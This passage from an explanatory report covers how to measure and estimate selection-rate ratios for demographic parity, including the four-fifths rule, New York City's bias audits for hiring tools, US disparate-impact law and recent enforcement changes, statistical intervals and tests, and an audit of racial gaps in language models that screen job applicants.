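The argument for dividing by the highest rate is that every difference between groups then appears as a ratio below one, regardless of the groups' sizes. The weakness is that every ratio depends on one group, which may be tiny. Suppose five people from a fourth group also apply and the employer selects three of them (60%) for interviews. Group C's ratio drops from 1 to 0.67, and all three large groups now have ratios below 0.8. The overall rate barely changes, from 30% to 30.2%.

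Comparing a group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else excludes the group from its own denominator, so a large group's disadvantage remains visible. The conversion formula works for this comparison with any number of groups. But averaging the other groups can hide differences among them, as it does for group A, and each group has a different denominator.

Dividing by the overall rate gives every group the same denominator, so nobody has to choose a reference group. The ratio also measures a group's representation among the people selected. Its drawback is that it depends on group size. If an analyst publishes the ratios for all groups, readers can remove this dependence by dividing one ratio by another, which gives the group-to-group ratio. For groups B and C, this is 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.5. Calculating the ratios to the overall rate from the group-to-group ratios also requires the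 group shares.

The group-to-group ratio is better for comparing employers or years with different mixes of applicants, while the ratio to the overall rate is better for checking whether a group gets its proportional share of places.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Section 4(D) contains the four-fifths rule, which divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the highest group rate. A result below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact, and a result above it generally is not. The section does not cover a result of exactly four-fifths.

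Group B's ratio of 0.69 in the interview example is below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer still selected 256 people from group A, it would need to select 52 people from group B, instead of 44, to reach the threshold, and 64 to reach parity.

The word "generally" makes this a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged some groups from applying. Larger differences may not count if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

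The exception for small numbers matters because a single decision can greatly change the result. If an employer selects 9 of 30 applicants from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67. One more selection from the second group raises the ratio to 1. When numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results over a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer has not kept the required records, agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure if the group is also underrepresented in the employer's workforce compared with the relevant labour market.

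Agencies first apply the rule to the selection process as a whole, an approach the Guidelines call the "bottom line". Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B pass a test, and the employer then hires 40% of the group A members who passed and 60% of the group B members who passed.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Hired, of those who passed | 40% | 60% | 1.50 (B to A) |
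| Hired, of all applicants | 20% | 18% | 0.90 |

The ratio for the test alone is well below four-fifths, but the ratio for the whole process is above it, so agencies would not usually act over the test. The exceptions include procedures that courts have found unrelated to the job in similar circumstances, such as some height or weight requirements.

The rule also uses only selection rates, which makes it lenient when an employer accepts most applicants. Selection rates of 96% and 80% give a ratio of 0.83, although the second group's rejection rate is five times the first group's. If every group has a selection rate of at least 80%, no group can fall below the threshold. Psychologists and lawyers had used the rule for more than 20 years when Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) gave reasons for caution about it in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*.

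### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City adopted a similar calculation for automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

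The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each category of race, ethnicity and sex. This is the category's selection rate divided by the rate of the category that the tool selects most often, so it has the same form as the four-fifths ratio. The law requires employers to disclose the ratio but does not set a minimum for it.

Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the audit replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, quote its definition as the rate at which people in a category score above the sample's median. The impact ratio divides each category's scoring rate by the highest category's rate. About half of the sample scores above the median, so a category's ratio to the overall rate is roughly twice its scoring rate.

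The median is a convenient common standard, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. In the earlier bell-curve example, group A made up 80% of the applicants and group B's average score was half a standard deviation lower. The ratio depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the top 8.7% | 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
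| Median | 53.9% | 34.4% | 0.64 |
| Selects the top 93.5% | 95% | 87.4% | 0.92 |

An audit would report 0.64 in all three cases. An employer who interviewed only the top 8.7% would produce a much larger disparity than the audit suggested. Even an impact ratio of one would not rule out a disparity at a higher cut-off.

Using the median also makes the ratio depend on group sizes again. If group B made up 80% of the applicants and neither group's scores changed, the median would fall and the ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.70. The group-to-group ratio does not depend on group size only when the selection rates are fixed, and here they change with the median.

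### Parity and legal liability

Whether a set of decisions satisfies demographic parity is a separate question from whether an employer broke the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to job performance.

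According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from within the Justice Department, a claim that reaches summary judgment or trial has three steps:

1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
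3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing must show that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A low ratio matters mainly at the first step, and it may not be enough even there. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers pointed to the high percentage of nonwhite employees in a salmon company's cannery jobs and the low percentage in its other jobs. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the specific practice responsible for the difference.

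An employer can therefore violate parity lawfully, for example by using a job-related test that one group passes less often. Trying to achieve parity can also break the law. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

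### US enforcement since April 2025

In May 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued *Title VII and AI*, a document on assessing the adverse impact of AI hiring tools. Since April 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, but individuals can still sue under Title VII.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), all agencies were to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and the administration was to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that relied on disparate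 impact.

The order also directed the attorney general to repeal or amend rules on disparate impact under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its own Title VI rules in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026, and now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

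The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can be biased.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the commission's approach was constitutional. The office concluded in an opinion of June 9, 2026, that it was not. It argued that the Guidelines allow liability based on unequal effects alone, and so push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. In its view, disparate impact should serve only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination.

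The Office of Legal Counsel would make claims harder to win at each of the three steps. People suing would have to meet a strict standard for proving causation. Employers would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Any alternative would have to work equally well, taking cost into account. The office's detailed objections concern the Guidelines' requirements for validating tests and the EEOC's encouragement of affirmative action, not the four-fifths calculation itself.

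The opinion changes the government's position, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it does not amend Title VII or bind courts. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick says that private plaintiffs can still bring claims and that courts continue to cite the Guidelines. Plaintiffs can also bring claims under state laws, which some states have recently strengthened, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*.

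Agencies have since acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its federal personnel regulations. The change took effect on July 31, 2026, and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. On October 28, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

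The EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting some of the data that reveal disparities. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the make-up of their workforce each year on the EEO-1 form. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the commission voted 2–1 in July to propose ending this requirement. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, while former Democratic commissioners said the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering discrimination. New York's bias audits use the form's categories, so the city may eventually need to define its own.

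The EEOC may rescind the four-fifths rule itself. By October 20, 2026, it had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines, and no completed rescission had been reported by early December. For now, an employer with a ratio below four-fifths is unlikely to face a federal disparate-impact investigation, but rejected applicants can still sue.

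## Estimating the ratio from a sample

For the employer who interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants, group B's ratio of 0.733 is exact for those 1,000 people. An auditor usually wants to know how the decision rule treats the groups in the long run, including future applicants. The 1,000 applicants are then a sample, and another 1,000 would have given a somewhat different ratio under the same rule. The population of interest can also be the one from which a model's training data were drawn. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates disparities that exist in that population before anyone trains a model on the data.

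### The estimate and its variance

Let n be the number of people in the sample and k the number selected, with n_a and k_a the same counts for group a. The plug-in estimate replaces each probability with the matching share of the sample:

R̂_a = p̂_a / p̂ = (k_a / n_a) / (k / n)

The hats mark estimates.

The uncertainty is easier to calculate for the logarithm of the ratio, because estimates of the logarithm spread more symmetrically. Taking logarithms also turns the division into a subtraction, ln R̂_a = ln p̂_a − ln p̂, which means that

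Var(ln R̂_a) = Var(ln p̂_a) + Var(ln p̂) − 2 Cov(ln p̂_a, ln p̂)

Each part follows from the delta method, which treats a small error in p̂ as changing ln p̂ by (p̂ − p) / p:

- The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p) / n. Dividing by p² gives (1 − p) / (np) for the variance of ln p̂.
- The same step for group a gives (1 − p_a) / (n_a p_a).
- Group a supplies a fraction n_a / n of the sample, and decisions about other people are independent of decisions about its members. The covariance of p̂_a and p̂ is therefore (n_a / n) × p_a(1 − p_a) / n_a = p_a(1 − p_a) / n. Dividing by p_a p gives (1 − p_a) / (np).

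Together, these give

Var(ln R̂_a) ≈ (1 − p_a) / (n_a p_a) + (1 − p) / (np) − 2(1 − p_a) / (np)

The last term is there because the group's members are also counted in the denominator. If the sample contains unusually many successful applicants from group a, both p̂_a and p̂ rise, and the two errors partly cancel. If group a includes everyone, the ratio is always one and the three terms add up to zero.

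For group B, the variance is 0.01773 + 0.00233 − 0.00520 = 0.01486. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.122. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of ln 0.733 = −0.310, from −0.549 to −0.071. Converting these limits back from logarithms gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.93 for the ratio. Over many samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

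Leaving out the last term makes the interval too wide, and the effect is much greater for a large group:

| | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Interval without the last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.067 | 1.02 to 1.11 | 0.93 to 1.23 |
| Group B | 0.733 | 0.58 to 0.93 | 0.56 to 0.97 |

An analyst who treated the two rates as independent would conclude that group A's ratio might well be 1, even though the same data show a clear disparity for group B.

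Geographers call the same ratio the location quotient and use it to compare an area with a wider region. *On the Location Quotient Confidence Interval* (Moineddin, Beyene and Boyle) derives its standard deviation with the delta method and assesses the result by simulation. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) tests its measures with standard statistical methods for proportions. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the large-sample distribution of the ratio of one group's selection rate to another's. A theorem in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) covers any smooth function of the shares in each combination of group and decision, so it applies to R_a.

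### Small samples and zero counts

Suppose the auditor sees only 100 applicants, and the employer selected 26 of 80 from group A and 4 of 20 from group B. Group B's ratio is 20% / 30% = 0.67, close to the earlier figure, but the variance of the log ratio is now 0.2 + 0.0233 − 0.0533 = 0.17. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.50.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the first term, which equals (1 − p_a) divided by the number of people selected from the group. Four successful applicants provide little information, however large the other group is. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people with the same mix.

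With counts this small, the approximation behind the interval is doubtful. Fisher's exact test avoids it. The test treats as fixed the 100 applicants, the 20 of them from group B, and the 30 interviews. If the employer handed out the interviews at random, the number going to group B would follow a known distribution with an average of six. The p-value is the probability of a number at least as unlikely as four, in either direction. It is 41%, which gives no reason to doubt parity. For all 1,000 applicants, the chi-squared statistic of 7.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006.

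If the employer selects nobody from group B, the estimated ratio is zero, so its logarithm is undefined and the variance formula divides by zero. The exact test still works. For example, if 20 of 100 applicants are from group B and 30 of the 100 get interviews, random selection would leave group B with no interviews only about three times in 10,000.

An analyst who needs an estimate can use smoothing, which adds a small number to each count. Ferrara and colleagues do this with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing what was plausible beforehand. Their default prior is equivalent to adding one person to each of the four combinations of group and decision. In the sample of 100, this raises group B's estimated ratio from 0.67 to 0.74. If the employer had given all 30 interviews to group A, smoothing would raise group B's ratio from zero to 0.15.

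Adding equal numbers of selected and rejected people pulls every group's rate towards 50%, which distorts the ratio when selection is rare. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 1,000 applicants, none of them from a group of five. After smoothing adds one selected and one rejected person to the group, it has one selection among seven people and a ratio of about 12, so it appears strongly favoured even though none of its members were selected. Dividing the added people between selection and rejection in proportion to the overall rate pulls the ratio towards one. Ferrara and colleagues allow such a choice, since an analyst can build earlier results into the prior.

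The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. A computer draws 1,000 applicants from the original 1,000 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the ratio for that draw. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Because each applicant's group and decision are drawn together, the overlap between numerator and denominator needs no separate correction.

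Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *fairmetrics*, provide software that calculates bootstrap intervals for group-to-group ratios, and note that existing tools for the same programming language give only point estimates. In their example, a model predicts death within 28 days for 17% of female hospital patients and 8% of male patients, a ratio of 2.12 with an interval from 1.49 to 3.04.

The bootstrap does not solve the problem of zero counts. If the sample contains no successful applicants from group B, neither does any resample, so the interval runs from zero to zero. This makes the estimate look certain even though the data are weak.

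### Why an interval that includes one does not show parity

The sample of 100 is compatible with parity, but also with group B's selection rate being less than a third of the overall rate. If the true rates are 32% and 22%, a standard test at the 5% level detects the disparity in only about one in eight samples of 100 applicants, compared with about 80% of samples of 1,000. An employer who keeps few records could therefore pass such a test repeatedly without treating the groups equally.

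Some groups are too small for a test to detect any disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of the population gets an unfavourable decision, a group whose members all get one must have at least 35 members for the result to be significant at the 5% level. This minimum is lower when unfavourable decisions are less common. At the employer's rejection rate of 70%, the same reasoning gives 11 people.

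To support a claim of parity, an auditor can choose a tolerance in advance and require the whole interval to fall inside it. When the true ratio is one, the variance formula simplifies to

Var(ln R̂_a) ≈ [(1 − p) / p] × (1/n_a − 1/n)

If the overall selection rate is 30% and the group makes up 20% of applicants, the sample needs at least about 720 applicants for an estimated ratio of exactly one to have a 95% interval within 0.8 to 1.25. In practice, an auditor would need more, because the estimate will rarely be exactly one.

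Very large samples create the opposite problem. With a million applicants, a ratio of 0.99 for group B would differ significantly from one, though few people would consider the difference important. Ferrara and colleagues found both problems when they trained models on the Adult income data and compared their statistical tests with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the gap in selection rates. In some small groups, the gap exceeded the limit but could have been due to chance. In one large group, the gap was within the limit but statistically significant. They call the second case a missed violation, which is correct if the standard is exact parity, but an auditor who deliberately chose a 10-point tolerance would disagree.

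### The lowest ratio among many groups

Auditors often report the group with the lowest ratio, which exaggerates disparity even when each group's estimate is sound. Suppose there are ten groups of 30 applicants, and the decision rule selects at a true rate of 30% in every group. Each group has nine successful applicants on average, but the counts vary by chance. The lowest of the ten counts averages 5.3, so the lowest ratio averages about 0.59 (0.57 under the usual normal approximation). The highest ratio averages about 1.44.

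In well over 90% of such samples, at least one group has a ratio below 0.8. If the auditor divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, as under the four-fifths rule, the result is typically about 0.4. These low values are due to chance rather than unequal treatment, because the lowest of ten estimates is mostly the one with the largest downward sampling error.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the problem affects every common way of summarising disparities across groups, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the largest distance from the average. When they simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, every summary overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

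Removing small groups reduces the error, but it leaves out the people who may most need protection. Pedreschi and colleagues ignored patterns that fitted less than 2% of the records. In the German credit data, 2% is 20 people, but in Adult it is 976. The researchers acknowledge that discrimination is likely to occur in much smaller groups.

Lum and colleagues instead correct the variance of the rates between groups. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates, so they subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. In the example with ten groups, sampling alone produces a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 / 30 = 0.007, or a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points. Subtracting this variance leaves zero on average, which matches the true variance. Dividing the corrected variance by p² gives the variance of the ratios.

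Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because the sample already contains chance differences between groups, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences. Across 1,000 simulations, the 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero with no correction or with only the first. With both corrections, 99.7% of them did. When the groups did differ, the intervals contained the true value 15.4% of the time without correction, 67.6% with one correction and 94.9% with both.

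The corrections changed the conclusion in an example using the Adult dataset. One measure was the share of high-income people whom a model correctly identified. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people.

A corrected variance measures how much the groups differ as a whole, but not which groups fare badly. Testing each group to find out raises the problem of multiple comparisons. If all ten groups have the same true rate and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

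### Testing many groups at once

The simplest way to account for testing several groups is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups and a 5% level, each group's test uses a threshold of 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes real disparities harder to detect, especially in small groups.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish certifying that disparities are within acceptable limits from flagging groups for further investigation. The two tasks call for different standards because a mistaken certification could leave people exposed to harm, while a false alarm in flagging is less serious.

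For certification, an auditor calculates bounds that hold for all groups at the same time. The auditor repeatedly resamples the data and, each time, records the largest movement in any group's estimated gap from the overall rate, scaled to allow for group size. The 95th percentile of these movements determines the margin for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups. In large samples, there is then a 95% chance that every bound is correct, so the auditor can look through all the groups and pick out the worst without invalidating the result.

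Cherian and Candès work with differences, but their method can also test a limit on the ratio. A group's ratio is below 0.8 exactly when p_a − 0.8p is negative, so the auditor can replace the target p with 0.8p. Their variance formula includes a covariance term for the overlap between a group and the whole sample, as the formula for ln R̂_a does.

One study flags groups while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The researchers applied this method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people wrongly labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend, was at least five percentage points above average. They set the false discovery rate at 10%, so an auditor who flags 20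 groups under that standard should expect about two mistaken flags.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a large-sample test if all four combinations of group and decision contain at least 30 people, and the Bayesian method otherwise. The smallest count in the full interview example is 44, so the large-sample test applies, but the sample of 100 needs the Bayesian method. Ferrara and colleagues test each group separately, so an auditor who searches through many groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

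*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also develops tests for very small groups, but argues for confidence intervals over Bayesian estimates. It says Bayesian models may estimate disparities more accurately but do not support the same statistical and ethical analysis.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring software, calculates group-to-group ratios for 1,746 positions. It marks ratios below 0.8 and separately tests whether a group's selection rate is significantly lower than that of the most selected group. The tests use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard way to control the false discovery rate. When there are more than two groups, the highest observed rate is probably inflated by chance, so an ordinary test against that group finds differences too often. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this bias, but comparing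 each group with the overall rate reduces it, because the reference no longer depends on which group had the highest observed rate.

### Whether a constraint carries over to new people

Sampling error also affects methods that enforce parity. When Calmon and colleagues alter training data, they can check their tolerance ε only on the records they have, which will differ from the true population. Their Proposition 3 bounds how much of the guarantee is lost.

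Suppose they design the alteration from n independent records, in which every combination of group and decision occurs and no ratio to the target is more than ε away from one. If they then apply the same alteration to the whole population, with probability 1 − β every ratio is within

ε + O(√[(1/n) ln(n/β)])

of one. The O means that the second part may be multiplied by a constant that does not depend on n. The extra distance shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, at nearly the same rate as an ordinary standard error.

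The constant matters a great deal, and it depends on the rarest combination of group and decision. The proof shows that, for a large enough sample, the ratio lies between (1 − ε)e^(−h) and (1 + ε)e^h, where

h = √( [3 / (nc)] × ln[ (1/β) (e(n + m)/m)^m ] )

Here c is the share of records in the rarest combination of group and decision, and m is the number of possible combinations of features, outcomes and groups. If the rarest combination becomes ten times rarer, h grows by a factor of about 3.2. Calmon and colleagues therefore suggest merging categories when data are limited, and caution that controlling discrimination may not be meaningful for groups with too few records.

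In the interview example, selected applicants from group B are the rarest combination, at 4.4% of all applicants. If there are 40 combinations of features, outcomes and groups, the tolerance is 0.1 and β is 5%, then h is 0.175 even with a million records, so the proposition guarantees only that the ratios are between 0.76 and 1.31. By comparison, measuring group B's ratio directly on a million new applicants would give a margin of error below 1%.

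The guarantee is this loose because it has to hold for any population with those categories. It shows that the constraint carries over to new people with enough records, but testing the finished rule on fresh data is much more informative. The proposition also assumes that the new people come from the same population as the original records, and it keeps the target fixed instead of using the new overall rate.

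### Missing and guessed group labels

All these calculations require knowing each person's group, which organisations often do not record. In a doctoral thesis on measuring fairness, Fabris (2022) treats the lack of sensitive attributes as a separate measurement problem.

If only some labels are missing, an auditor can calculate the lowest and highest ratios that the data allow. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants leave the question about their group blank, and 30 of them get interviews. Of the others, 180 say they belong to group B, and 40 of those get interviews. Among people with known labels, group B's selection rate is 22.2%, or 0.74 times the overall rate of 30%. If the 70 unsuccessful applicants with missing labels all belong to group B and the 30 successful ones do not, the ratio is (40 / 250) / 0.3 = 0.53. If the 30 belong to group B and the 70 do not, it is (70 / 210) / 0.3 = 1.11.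 With a tenth of the labels missing, the auditor cannot tell whether group B is at a disadvantage, and a larger sample with the same proportion of blanks would not help.

Auditors sometimes guess labels from names or addresses. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, they pull the ratio towards one. Suppose the guesses wrongly place 100 members of group A in group B and 50 members of group B in group A. The people labelled B then include 150 true members, of whom 33 get interviews, and 100 members of group A, of whom 32 do. Their selection rate is 65 / 250 = 26%, and the ratio is 0.87 instead of 0.73. In general,

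ratio for people labelled B = vR_B + (1 − v)R_A

where v is the share of people labelled B who really belong to group B, here 0.6. An auditor who checks a random subset of the labels can estimate this share, and the corresponding one for people labelled A, and then solve for the true ratios.

The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions. For example, members of group B whose names are common in group A may be more likely both to get an interview and to be mislabelled. Suppose 40 such people are mislabelled, 16 of them get interviews, and all the other labels are correct. The remaining 160 members of group B get 28 interviews, which gives a ratio of 0.58 and exaggerates the disparity.

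### Samples that do not represent the applicants

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for error that arises because the sample differs systematically from the people subject to the decision rule.

A sample can distort the ratio even if it is drawn the same way from each group. Suppose an employer keeps the records of everyone selected but only half of those rejected, in both groups. An auditor then sees 44 successful and 78 unsuccessful applicants from group B, and 300 successful and 350 unsuccessful applicants overall. Group B's ratio appears to be 36.1% / 46.2% = 0.78, closer to one than the true 0.73. The auditor can correct this by counting each rejected applicant twice, but only if they know how the employer kept the records.

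A more serious problem arises when the audited organisation chooses the sample. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, showed that an organisation can sometimes select records that make a failing system appear compliant and still pass statistical checks of whether the sample is representative. They recommend that auditors not leave the choice of sample to the organisation, and keep the right to examine the full dataset or request more records. They also advise using large samples and several different tests of representativeness, which leave less room for manipulation than a single test on a small sample.

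### Monitoring decisions over time

An annual audit can find a disparity only after the decisions have affected people. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) describes software that updates its estimates as each decision arrives and raises an alert once there is enough evidence of a disparity. The software first groups related events into independent trials. With COMPAS, for example, a person's risk assessment and any later offence belong to the same trial, even if they are years apart. Treating related events as separate observations would make the estimates seem more precise than they are.

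Baumeister and colleagues tested the method on simulated job applications and university seminar places, where they knew which systems were unfair, and on the real COMPAS data. The method detected the unfair simulated systems without too many false alarms on the fair ones. In the COMPAS data, it gave an early alert about a bias that journalists had found only after the fact.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If an employer satisfies parity and tests each month's new applicants at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 46%. Monthly samples are also smaller. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year has about 83 a month, so the interval for one month would be even wider than the one from 0.30 to 1.50 for the sample of 100. Pooling several months narrows the interval but makes a recent change take longer to detect.

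### An audit of language models that screen applicants

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested how 14 language models screen job applicants. They created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model received a real US job posting and one candidate at a time, and answered yes or no on whether to call the candidate back. The audit used 24,024 pairs per model, four for each of 6,006 postings.

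They report the gap between the callback rates for the two sets of names. Because the groups are of equal size, each is half the gap away from the overall rate, so the ratio for Black-coded names is

R = 1 + (callback rate for Black-coded names − callback rate for White-coded names) / (2p)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the overall callback rate is 42% and the gap is 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black-coded names. The ratio is 1 + 3.01 / 84 = 1.036 for Black-coded names and 0.964 for White-coded names. The intervals in the table come from the published intervals for the gap and are calculated as if the rounded callback rate were exact.

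| Model | Release | Callback rate | Gap in favour of Black-coded names | Ratio for Black-coded names | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | −2.12 points | 0.988 | 0.987 to 0.990 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 points | 1.036 | 1.030 to 1.042 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 0.16 points | 1.006 | 0.990 to 1.023 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 points | 1.012 | 1.010 to 1.015 |

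Llama had the largest racial gap in the audit. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White-coded names, while every later model either favoured Black-coded names or showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 may explain the reversal. However, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model in the audit, so the comparison with earlier models depends on it alone.

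GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio of 0.988 for Black-coded names looks close to parity partly because the model accepted 91% of all candidates. It rejected about 10.1% of candidates with Black-coded names and 9% of candidates overall, a ratio of 1.12.

The variance formula for independent people would give Llama an interval of 1.025 to 1.046, wider than the one in the table. The audit's interval is narrower because both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications and apply for the same job, which removes much of the random variation. Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings in their bootstrap to account for the similarity of pairs that share a posting. They applied a Bonferroni correction because they were testing 14 models, and two of the smaller differences, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, were then no longer significant.

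These narrow intervals describe the effect of a name on otherwise identical applications. Real applicants differ in education and experience, so a model with a ratio of one in this audit could still select groups at very different rates in use. A model that responds to names in the audit could also select groups at equal rates in use, if differences in the applicant pool offset that response.

The form of the test can also affect the estimated ratio. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presents models with two equally qualified candidates. When the models could choose neither, they selected White candidates for software engineering jobs more often than Black candidates, contrary to the results when they had to choose one. The disparities also varied with the model and the job. An employer who wants to know the ratio for its own system therefore needs to test it with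 the instructions, answer options and jobs it uses.

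## Conflicts with accuracy, equal error rates and calibration

The base rate of group a, written b_a, is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted, such as the share of loan applicants who would repay. When base rates differ between groups, a rule that satisfies demographic parity must make some errors. It also can't satisfy equalized odds unless its decisions carry no information about the outcome, and it can never satisfy sufficiency.

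A perfect predictor selects exactly the people for whom the outcome is true, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. If b is the base rate of the whole population, the ratio is

R_a = b_a / b

Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of loan applications from groups A and B, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, so the overall base rate is 40%. If the bank lent to exactly the people who would repay, the ratios would be 50 / 40 = 1.25 for group A and 30 / 40 = 0.75 for group B.

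### The minimum error under parity

A rule makes two kinds of error. It can select people for whom the outcome is false (false positives) or reject people for whom it is true (false negatives). Let f_a and m_a be the shares of group a that receive each kind. The people selected are those for whom the outcome is true, minus the false negatives, plus the false positives, so

p_a = b_a − m_a + f_a

The group's error rate is f_a + m_a, which is at least as large as the difference between f_a and m_a. Therefore

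error rate in group a ≥ |p_a − b_a|

Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate, c. The bank's error rates for the two groups then add up to at least |c − 0.5| + |c − 0.3|. This lower bound is smallest, at 0.2, when c is between 0.3 and 0.5. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is half the sum of the two groups' error rates, so it is at least 10%.

Even a bank with perfect foresight would face this minimum, but it could choose who bears the errors:

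| Selection rate for both groups | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 20%, all loans to people who will not repay | 10% |
| 40% | 10%, all rejections of people who would repay | 10%, all loans to people who will not repay | 10% |
| 30% | 20%, all rejections of people who would repay | None | 10% |

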